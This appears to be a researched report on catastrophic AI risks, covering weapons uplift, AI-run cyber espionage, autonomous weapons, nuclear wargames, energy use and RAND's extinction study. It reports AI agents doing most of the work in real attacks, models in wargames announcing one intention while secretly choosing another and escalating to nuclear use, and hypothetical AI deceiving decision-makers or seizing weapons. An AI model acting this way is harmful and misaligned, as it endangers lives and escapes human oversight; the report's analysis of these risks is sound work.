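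In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident whether the model had CB-1 capabilities, but treated it as having them. It concluded that Mythos 5 did not have CB-2 capabilities, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Mythos 5 was poor at generating open-ended ideas and recovering from critical errors. Even so, Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts and materially increase their chances of success. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

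Some of the evidence came from small exercises with people. In one, five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced AI user, worked on scenarios for a biological catastrophe. In another, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. The chemists generally found the uplift moderate. Specialists who tested the model separately rated it close to a specialist in a few areas. The resulting attack plans looked plausible on paper, but they depended on untested physics and on solving problems of scale, and the model could not resolve either. It also made arithmetic errors and proposed over-optimistic plans that it later had to revise. Because only ten chemists took part, a few unusually skilled people could have changed the result.

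Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 suggests that a model can score well on biology tests but do poorly on longer practical work. Opus 5 scored 59% on difficult virology questions on which human experts averaged 22%, and it matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several automated biology tests. In a 24-hour, open-ended protein-design project, however, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 requested designs, while Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in another because it spent too much time checking its own work. Three attempts are too few to rank the models reliably, but they show a weakness that the shorter tests missed.

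Anthropic's findings are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, though they sound more alarming. Hong and colleagues studied novices, who may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Anthropic's exercises involved newer models and people with doctorates or long experience of using AI. Hong and colleagues also measured physical results, while Anthropic mostly assessed plans and answers, and a model can improve a plan without improving anyone's ability to carry it out.

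Hong and colleagues also apply the opposite burden of proof from Anthropic. Their main analysis would have counted an effect only if chance was an unlikely explanation, whereas Anthropic takes precautions unless it can be confident that a capability is absent. If AI really makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, a trial of 153 people could easily miss the effect, and a developer could still be right to restrict the model.

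Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its products. This could bias its judgements in either direction, since it might want a model to look safe or to look powerful. The trial was more independent, but its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. The Forum had a seat on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design.

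### Cyber attack on simulated and real targets

Cyber attackers need no dangerous materials or laboratory, and can usually try again easily after a failure. AI can also carry out much of a cyber attack itself, whereas in a biological attack it mostly advises the people who do the physical work.

The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, described tests from April 2026 on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full takeover required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that preceded Mythos 5, completed 22 steps on average and was the first model to complete all 32. In May, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version did better and became the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling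 Tower", which includes industrial systems.

| Model | Results published | Company network taken over | Industrial simulation completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | No success reported |

These networks were easier targets than those of most large organisations. The institute had already given the models access to them, nobody was defending them, and the models were not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute therefore draws no conclusion about attacks on well-defended systems.

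Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated Mythos's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their argument that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber tests. The institute's results don't show whether this is true, since a difference between three and six successes in ten attempts could easily be due to chance. But if the two models are similar, more than one company already has a model with these abilities.

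Real attacks also provide evidence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

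The AI also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret. The attackers had state support, so their success does not prove that an ordinary criminal could have done the same. But Anthropic predicted that less experienced groups would be able to carry out attacks on this scale.

By September 2026, Anthropic had evidence that some individuals and small groups could use AI to run cyber campaigns that, in its view, would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a politically motivated hacker and several criminals who each attacked multiple victims. One criminal broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had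 banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they coordinate AI tools rather than for their own technical skill.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it can see only how its own models are used. The cases show that small groups can now run large campaigns, but not how common such campaigns are or how much damage the same people would have done without AI.

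### What would make a cyber attack catastrophic

None of these attacks came close to the Delphi study's thresholds for a catastrophe, one million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. If the theft from the software supplier had cost each of the 200 customers a hypothetical 10 million dollars, the total would have been 2 billion. At that rate, an attacker would have to hit 10,000 organisations to reach 100 billion.

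Causing a million deaths would be harder still, because stolen data does not usually kill anyone. An attacker would probably have to shut down something people need to survive, such as electricity, clean water or hospitals, over a large area. The shutdown would have to outlast backup supplies, with engineers unable to restore service by hand or replace damaged equipment quickly.

AI could make some of these conditions easier to meet. Organisations run different equipment and software, so an attacker once had to spend time learning each system. Anthropic reports that AI now makes unusual systems easy to understand, which weakens that protection. AI agents could also attack many targets at once. The success in the industrial simulation suggests that a model might reach the machines that control physical processes, at least where nobody is defending them. In one real case, criminals who had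 broken into an energy company claimed they could control the electric-vehicle chargers in its customers' homes.

Motive is another obstacle. Criminals who demand a ransom need victims who can still pay, and spies want to stay unnoticed. Most people with the ability to carry out a large cyber attack therefore have reasons not to cause a general collapse. A group like Aum Shinrikyo or a government at war would not share those reasons. A criminal attack could also spread much further than intended.

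### Skill, materials and defence

Many experts doubt that a lack of information is what limits biological attacks. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London quoted in Playtech.ro's *AI ar putea schimba regulile jocului în dezvoltarea armelor biologice*, argues that AI can amplify expertise but does not replace it. On this view, a chatbot does not turn a novice into an expert, and the more immediate danger comes from states and well-funded organisations that already have laboratories and trained scientists.

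This is a good reason to worry less about complete beginners, but small groups can include experts. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. The cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon, since legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics. That ambiguity also makes misuse hard to block without obstructing useful science. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology when it released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

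Practical skill may also be less of a barrier than critics assume. Hong and colleagues expected beginners to struggle with growing cells unless an experienced person showed them how, but more than half of the participants without AI succeeded. Nearly everyone failed the later tasks, partly because the models gave wrong answers, and better models should make fewer such mistakes. Automation could also reduce the need for skilled people. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much laboratory work OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself in a simulation. A simulation is much more forgiving than a real laboratory, so this is at most an early sign.

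Access to materials is a firmer limit, because advice cannot supply a restricted substance. Governments can strengthen this limit without regulating AI. For example, the United States recently introduced rules on ordering synthetic DNA to make biological terrorism harder. However, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that small machines for making DNA could let people avoid commercial suppliers' checks.

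Defenders also benefit from AI. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 espionage campaign, and the AI Security Institute notes that defenders have become much better at finding weaknesses in software. If they repair these weaknesses before attackers find them, more capable AI could make cyber attacks less dangerous. But repairs take time, and many organisations are slow to install them. Anthropic also describes a group of Russian-speaking spies whose AI agents kept rebuilding the group's malicious software until security products no longer detected it. In theory, such attackers could change their tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them.

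In biology, AI may help researchers develop vaccines and treatments faster. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the UK has created an AI Biosecurity Lab for this purpose and to prevent misuse, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. But people still have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine once it is designed, and a contagious disease keeps spreading in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the attacker has the advantage in biology. That advantage is smaller if a country detects outbreaks early and has stockpiled protective equipment.

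## Weaponisation by states: autonomous weapons and military escalation

Critch and Russell separate weaponisation by states from weaponisation by criminals, and precautions that stop a criminal may not stop a state. A criminal usually depends on software that someone else wrote. Critch and Russell imagine a developer who releases a tool that describes photographs but refuses any that show a person. The developer also scrambles the program so that users cannot remove the check, although the most secure scrambling methods were still too inefficient for practical use in 2023. Such a precaution might also hold back a government without a strong AI laboratory, but a government that has one can build its own tool without the check.

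States also have money, factories and legal authority, and an army that deploys autonomous weapons may not be breaking any law. Rivalry adds to the problem, because a government may fear that its enemies will not hold back even if it does.

### Autonomous weapons in current wars

A lethal autonomous weapon can use its sensors to select and attack people or other targets without a person choosing each one. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) uses a similar definition. A drone that a soldier steers into a truck while watching its video is remotely controlled, whereas one sent to an area to attack any tank it recognises is autonomous. Some weapons fall in between, such as a drone that steers itself for the last few hundred metres towards a target a person has chosen.

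Public evidence about the use of autonomous weapons is thin. A United Nations (UN) report from March 2021 described a first attack by autonomous drones, in Libya, according to newstes.ru's *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (2021). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that weapons with autonomous features have more recently raised concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* cites activists who say that armies have used drones that strike independently only in select instances. Campaigners have little reason to understate the problem, so this is probably about right. Outsiders also find it hard to check whether a strike was autonomous, since the same drone may be able to fly with or without a person approving the strike.

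Militaries use language models differently, to help people analyse information and plan. The US military used Anthropic's Claude during its January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). xAI has also agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems.

### Three paths to mass harm

**Cheap weapons that need few soldiers.** An army normally has to recruit, train and feed soldiers, and some of them may refuse to fire on civilians. If one operator could launch a thousand drones that found their own targets, the main limit would be how many drones the army could buy. Critch and Russell warn that the technology for battles between drones is not far from the technology for killing people in large numbers.

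If one side's weapons react in seconds, the other side has a reason to automate its own response. Hendrycks and colleagues fear "automated warfare", in which accidents escalate before people can intervene. Unlike the losses in the 2010 stock market flash crash, the resulting deaths could not be reversed.

**AI near nuclear weapons.** *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden also agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests extending that agreement to every nuclear-armed state. These promises leave room for AI in early warning, intelligence and advice, so a president could keep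 them and still order a launch because software had wrongly reported an attack.

### How one error could escalate

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a tense dispute over an island.

1. State A's software misreads a military exercise in State B as preparation for a missile strike.
2. State A moves its own missiles out of their bases to protect them, and sends armed drones towards State B's launchers.
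3. State B's sensors detect the drones, and its automated defences shoot them down.
4. State A's software treats the shooting as further evidence that an attack is coming.
5. Leaders on both sides have minutes to decide, and each fears losing its missiles if it waits.

Only the first warning is false. State B does see drones approaching, and State A does lose them. Better sensors would not reveal the mistake at this stage, because the leaders need to work out why the other side is acting this way.

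A real false alarm, on 26 September 1983, ended much earlier than the imagined crisis. A Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with so few, and told his superiors the alarm was false. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Petrov stopped the process at step 1, before any Soviet forces moved and gave the Americans a reason to respond. An automated system that moved weapons as soon as the alarm sounded could have reached step 2 before he had made his decision.

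People are not always cautious. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American warships dropped low-explosive depth charges near a Soviet submarine to make it surface. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the crew had no radio contact and did not know whether a world war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, and on any other submarine in the area their agreement would have been enough to launch it. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait for orders. Human control is therefore a weak safeguard unless the person in charge has time to think, and preferably a colleague who can object.

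### Wargames with language models

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an early test of how language models behave in simulated crises. Five models directed eight simulated countries, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. Much more capable models have since replaced them.

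In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended.

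At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Models threatened strategic nuclear attacks, which target an enemy's homeland, in 76%. They never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower but still extreme level of escalation, and the accident rule raised it to the maximum.

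GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A developer who tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the experiment does not fully isolate their effect.

Jensen and colleagues asked many more questions, but simpler ones. Experts wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

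Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the prompts they included both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An official who asked once could therefore get advice that the same model would not repeat.

Payne's 95% is a share of games, while Jensen and colleagues' 2% is a share of single answers, so the results are closer than they look. Payne's two-player games lasted almost 16 turns on average, or about 31 choices per game. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once. A tendency that looks rare in a one-question test could therefore matter in a long crisis. The rest of the gap may arise because the models in Payne's games responded to each other's threats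 and could win or lose.

Neither experiment measures the probability of a real nuclear war. Panda and Reddie argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that such games provide evidence about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They suspect that models escalate partly because writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than restraint or accepting defeat. Governments' public statements also tend to exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them.

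The experiments are more relevant to AI's role as an adviser. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios, but militaries already use such systems to support decisions. If an AI adviser repeatedly suggests nuclear threats, leaders may come to see them as normal. No people took part in either experiment, so it is unknown whether leaders would take the advice. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice format left out options such as private talks or asking for more information.

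### Whether AI could make war less deadly

AI might also reduce deaths in war. A drone does not fire out of panic or revenge, and an army can risk one to check whether a building contains civilians. Critch and Russell mention the hope that countries could settle wars through battles between machines, with no human casualties. They also suggest that AI could help negotiate peace treaties, though they call this a long shot.

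Human Rights Watch and its partner organisations warn about indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability when a machine kills unlawfully. The International Committee of the Red Cross adds that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable, unlike a bullet with a known path. Better technology might reduce some of these problems, but accuracy protects civilians only if the attacker wants to spare them. A weapon that can reliably tell soldiers from civilians could also help a government hunt down civilians. A country that lost a battle between drones might keep fighting if it still had soldiers and believed that its survival was at stake.

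Automating nuclear threats might make deterrence steadier, because enemies may find a threat more believable if leaders cannot lose their nerve and call it off. Payne cites research by Horowitz and colleagues that supports this, but considers it troubling for stability in a crisis. A system that responds automatically to an attack would also respond to a false alarm. In Payne's games, opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. When Claude played against itself, each side found the other's threats highly credible, yet the game escalated to nuclear use by the fourth turn.

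AI could also make early warning more accurate, which would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch unless leaders' trust in the warnings grew faster than their accuracy. Suppose a country has ten false alarms in a decade, and its leaders have a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching in response to each. The risk of a mistaken launch over the decade is about 1%. If better software cuts the number of false alarms to one, but leaders trust it so much that the chance of launching rises to 1 in 50, the risk doubles to 2%.

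### The UN talks

No treaty specifically restricts lethal autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states make decisions by consensus. At the 2021 review conference, Russia, India, the United States and others doubted the need for a new treaty, and the conference ended with an agreement to keep talking.

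The next review conference, in Geneva in November 2026, ended similarly. A group of government experts had prepared a list of possible elements for an agreement, and Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russia's objections to procedure, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). On 21 November, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising to make it binding.

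Some observers want countries to prepare for talks outside the convention, so that no single government could block a treaty. Supporters could then agree on one sooner, but it would not bind the military powers that stayed out, which are the countries best able to build autonomous weapons in large numbers.

### Which path could kill a million people

All three could, but they depend on very different assumptions. If one autonomous drone in ten killed one person, killing a million people would take ten million drones. A large industrial state could plausibly build that many over several years. It would also need a way to deliver them, a population without effective defences, and a government willing to continue after the first hundred thousand deaths. This is most plausible in a long war or a genocide. States have killed more than a million people in both without AI, so the added danger is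 that a government could do it with fewer soldiers and less cooperation from its own people.

Fast escalation would not require large numbers of new weapons, because most deaths would come from weapons states already have. A clash between automated border defences might kill hundreds before commanders stopped it. To kill a million, it would have to start a long war between large armies or lead to the use of nuclear weapons. The critical assumption is that leaders could not stop the fighting even after they understood how it began.

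Of the three paths, nuclear use is the most credible way for AI to cause a million deaths, because it requires the least to reach that scale. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed roughly 100,000 people, and most of today's strategic warheads are several times more powerful, so about ten of them exploding over large cities could kill more than a million. AI could contribute to this without building or launching anything, if leaders believed a false warning or bad advice, had no time to check it and chose to strike cities or military targets close to them. We can't tell how likely this is from the history of false alarms or the wargames, but it depends more on how much time governments leave for someone like Petrov to doubt a warning or advice than on how capable AI becomes.

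## Ecological harm: resource use, deliberate damage and displacement

AI could also harm people without a war or an attack, by damaging the natural systems that give them food, water and a stable climate. Lists of AI risks usually have one entry for this, often called "environmental harm", but researchers have three different dangers in mind:

- The footprint of AI is the electricity, carbon emissions, water and minerals involved in building and running it. Chin and the MIT repository both use "environmental" in this sense.
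- Deliberate damage means that a person or an AI system wrecks a natural system on purpose, for example by releasing gases that overheat the planet. Researchers at RAND studied this possibility in 2025.
- Displacement means that an economy run by AI systems uses up or alters the things people need to live. Andrew Critch describes it in his story of the "production web", and Dan Hendrycks fears that competition will select for AI systems that push people aside.

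AI's environmental footprint is already measurable, but it is the least likely of these dangers to threaten humanity's survival. Displacement could end in extinction, though the case for it is based entirely on argument.

### How much electricity AI uses

Most AI models run in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. Data centres used 485 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's demand, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expected their use to reach about 950 billion kilowatt-hours by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today. That would be 3% of the world's demand.

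Only part of the electricity data centres use is for AI, since they also handle email, films and bank records. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for data centres as a whole. According to Enlit World, the IEA projects that AI-focused centres will use 465 TWh in 2030, three times as much as in 2025. This implies that they used about 155 TWh in 2025, a third of the data centre total, and would use about half of the total by 2030. These shares are rough, because ordinary data centres also run some AI and companies disclose little about their energy use.

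The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* raised the projection slightly, to 1,000 TWh by 2030. AI-optimised facilities account for about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The projection would be higher if shortages of memory chips, power equipment and grid connections were not holding growth back.

Carbon emissions depend on where the electricity comes from. The International Energy Agency expects that by 2030 coal will supply about half the electricity for AI data centres in China, natural gas about 60% for data centres in the United States, and renewable sources about 70% in the European Union. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports these figures and a projected 70% rise in data-centre emissions by 2030, which would be slower than the growth in electricity use.

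The harm from water use and mining is harder to add up because it depends on the place. Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, which matters far more in a dry town than beside a large river. Chips and power electronics require minerals that a few countries supply, and mining them can poison nearby land and rivers. These harms can be serious for local people, but nobody has shown how they would add up to a million deaths.

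### Rebound and savings elsewhere

Better technology is reducing the energy used per AI task, which the IEA estimates has fallen at least tenfold each year recently. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

Total consumption still rises because people use AI more often and for more demanding tasks. Generating a video or having an agent carry out a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If the energy per task fell to a tenth while people ran 15 times as many tasks of the same kind, total use would rise by 50%.

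Economists call this a rebound effect when the saving itself causes some of the extra use. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons described an early case in which more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper and Britain burned more coal. AI's growth is only partly a rebound, since some people would have started using it even without the efficiency gains. AI could also increase energy use indirectly by speeding up economic growth, which would lead people to buy more. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%.

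AI may also cut emissions in other industries. Software can find waste in factories, prevent equipment failures and let existing cables carry more power. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use worldwide. That is roughly 3,600 TWh, more than three times the electricity that data centres are likely to use in 2030, so AI could save more energy than it consumed if the world achieved these savings.

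But achieving the potential saving of 13 exajoules depends on overcoming obstacles such as a lack of digital skills and restricted access to data. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the savings are arriving more slowly than the demand. Extra economic growth could also cancel the savings, since 3% lies within the IEA's range for the growth effect. An oil company can use similar software to extract fuel more cheaply. The slides from IEA (2025) conclude that AI's net effect on emissions depends on how people use it.

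The emissions that AI could save and the emissions it causes also come largely from different systems. A program that controls a cement kiln may be tiny compared with a model that generates video. A government could encourage kiln programs and tax the electricity used by video models, so the potential savings are a weak defence of the whole industry's emissions.

### From electricity to money and deaths

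Published estimates of climate damage make it possible to compare the footprint with the Delphi study's thresholds for a catastrophe, which are 100 billion dollars in losses or 1 million deaths. The calculation below starts with one year of emissions at the 2025 level and is not a forecast.

1. Carbon dioxide: if each kilowatt-hour releases 0.4 kilograms, roughly the world average, 485 TWh release 194 million tonnes. The IEA projects that data-centre emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 175 million now, so 194 million may be slightly too high.
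2. Money: the social cost of carbon is the present value of all the future damage done by one extra tonne. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put it at 190 dollars in 2023, for a tonne emitted in 2020. At that price, 194 million tonnes do about 37 billion dollars of damage.
3. Deaths: in "The Mortality Cost of Carbon" (2021), the economist Daniel Bressler estimated that every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. At that rate, 194 million tonnes cause about 44,000 deaths.

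The table extends this to five years. The rows with growth assume that data-centre emissions rise evenly to 70% above their 2025 level by 2030, and that the AI-focused share rises from a third to a half.

| Five years of emissions | Carbon dioxide (million tonnes) | Damage (billion dollars) | Deaths by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 level | 970 | 184 | 219,000 |
| All data centres, with growth | 1,380 | 262 | 311,000 |
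| AI-focused data centres, 2025 level | 310 | 59 | 70,000 |
| AI-focused data centres, with growth | 610 | 116 | 138,000 |

Data centres as a whole easily pass the financial threshold but reach less than a third of the threshold for deaths. AI-focused data centres pass the financial threshold only if they grow as projected, and then only narrowly. Their death toll stays below 150,000.

The disagreement comes mostly from the thresholds. Setting them at 100 billion dollars of damage and a million deaths equates one death with 100,000 dollars of damage, whereas the EPA's and Bressler's figures together imply about 840,000 dollars of damage for each death. Emissions therefore reach the damage threshold at 526 million tonnes but the death threshold only at 4.4 billion tonnes. We cannot add the two results, because the EPA's figure already includes a value for lost lives.

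Both estimates are very uncertain. At the 51 dollars a tonne that the US government used in 2021, emissions from all data centres, including growth, would do only 70 billion dollars of damage. Bressler counted only deaths from changes in temperature, not those from floods, hunger or war. His central estimate assumed that the world does little to cut emissions and warms by about 4°C by 2100. With strong cuts, each tonne would cause about half as many deaths. His high estimate is three times the central one, which would bring the total for all data centres, including growth, to about 930,000 deaths. His low estimate is below zero, because warming also prevents some deaths from cold.

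Timing matters more than any of this. The table counts all the harm that five years of emissions would eventually cause, most of it decades later. If we count only the harm within those five years, data centres fall far below both thresholds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts in the Delphi study nevertheless gave environmental harm more than a 10% chance of reaching catastrophic scale in that time, even with practical precautions. They may have been thinking of other losses, since environmental damage is only one of the ten kinds of harm on the study's scale.

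By the same arithmetic, airlines would also pass both thresholds in five years at their 2023 rate of about 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Data centres cause only a small part of global warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the world by about 0.45°C, so 1.38 billion tonnes would add less than a thousandth of a degree. AI's footprint is therefore a reason to clean up electricity supplies, but it is unlikely to pose an existential risk.

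Chin compares it to the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, which thinned the ozone layer and increased skin cancer among people who had no part in making or selling them. In both cases, manufacturers and customers benefit while other people bear much of the harm. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which is an encouraging precedent. However, manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, while data centres will still need electricity and can only switch to cleaner ways of generating it.

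### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, starts from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Its three researchers, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove this. Because an attacker who wanted to damage the climate would not use carbon dioxide, they looked for more effective methods.

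Michael Vermeer led a study of whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team set the threshold at human extinction rather than the collapse of society. They chose three dangers that people already regard as existential and worked out what AI would have to do in each to cause extinction.

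**Nuclear war.** The team considered three ways for AI to bring about a nuclear attack: a government gives it a role in launch decisions, it deceives the people who make those decisions, or it takes control of the weapons without permission. None of these would plausibly cause human extinction. Even if all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads exploded, they could not hit everyone directly or contaminate all farmland, and they would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would survive the cold and hunger that followed.

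A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. The researchers thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but isolated communities would hide. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to find and kill those communities after the people who maintained its power stations and computers had died. The researchers could not tell whether pathogens were a likely route to extinction, but they could not rule it out.

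**Malicious geoengineering** is changing the climate on purpose to cause harm. The team concluded that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

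Geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The report calls it "a true extinction threat", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), but says it is unclear how AI would help bring it about. AI might coordinate factories and conceal their purpose, but it would still be running one of the largest chemical projects in history in secret.

That secrecy would be hard to keep. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported from air measurements that someone was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11, a gas banned by the Montreal Protocol, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. An attacker who released 300 million tonnes over 30 years would emit more than 700 times as much each year. Storing the gas and releasing it all at once would avoid that kind of detection, but the attacker would have to hide the stockpile as well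 as the factories.

Across the three cases, the team identified four things an AI system would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of killing everyone;
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that extinction would not happen by accident in any of these cases, and that an AI system lacking any of the four requirements would fail. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally. The last requirement fits pathogens better than geoengineering, since a gas that lasts for centuries would go on heating the planet after the AI system had stopped working. A human attacker could also supply the objective and use AI only as a tool.

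The report covers three methods one at a time, although the researchers recognised that an attacker could combine them, for example by using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a pandemic. They also noted that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. They did not find a plausible route from nuclear war to extinction, but this does not prove that none exists.

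In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of these dangers, objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI system would restrict itself to these methods. It also argues that AI could take control without killing many people, just as the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once in control, the AI system could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

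This is a fair criticism of anyone who reads the report as an estimate of the total risk from AI, but it does less to weaken the report's narrower finding that killing everyone directly is hard. The Dutch example is also weaker evidence than it seems. Britain lost more than 40,000 civilians to German bombing in 1940 and 1941 and did not surrender, so people's willingness to give in depends on much more than the number of dead.

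RAND's test of extinction is also far stricter than the thresholds for a catastrophe. Under that test, a nuclear war that left a few million survivors would not count as an extinction threat, though it would be one of the worst events in history. Deliberate damage to the climate could likewise kill millions with far less greenhouse gas than extinction would require. Vermeer opposes halting AI development, given its benefits, but recommends restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, cutting nuclear arsenals and monitoring more closely for pandemics. These measures would help whether the attacker was an AI system or a person.

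### An economy that no longer needs people

Displacement can happen without an attacker or any wish to do harm. In Critch's story of the production web, automated companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. Critch told it in an online essay, "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021), and he and Stuart Russell used it again in *TASRA*.

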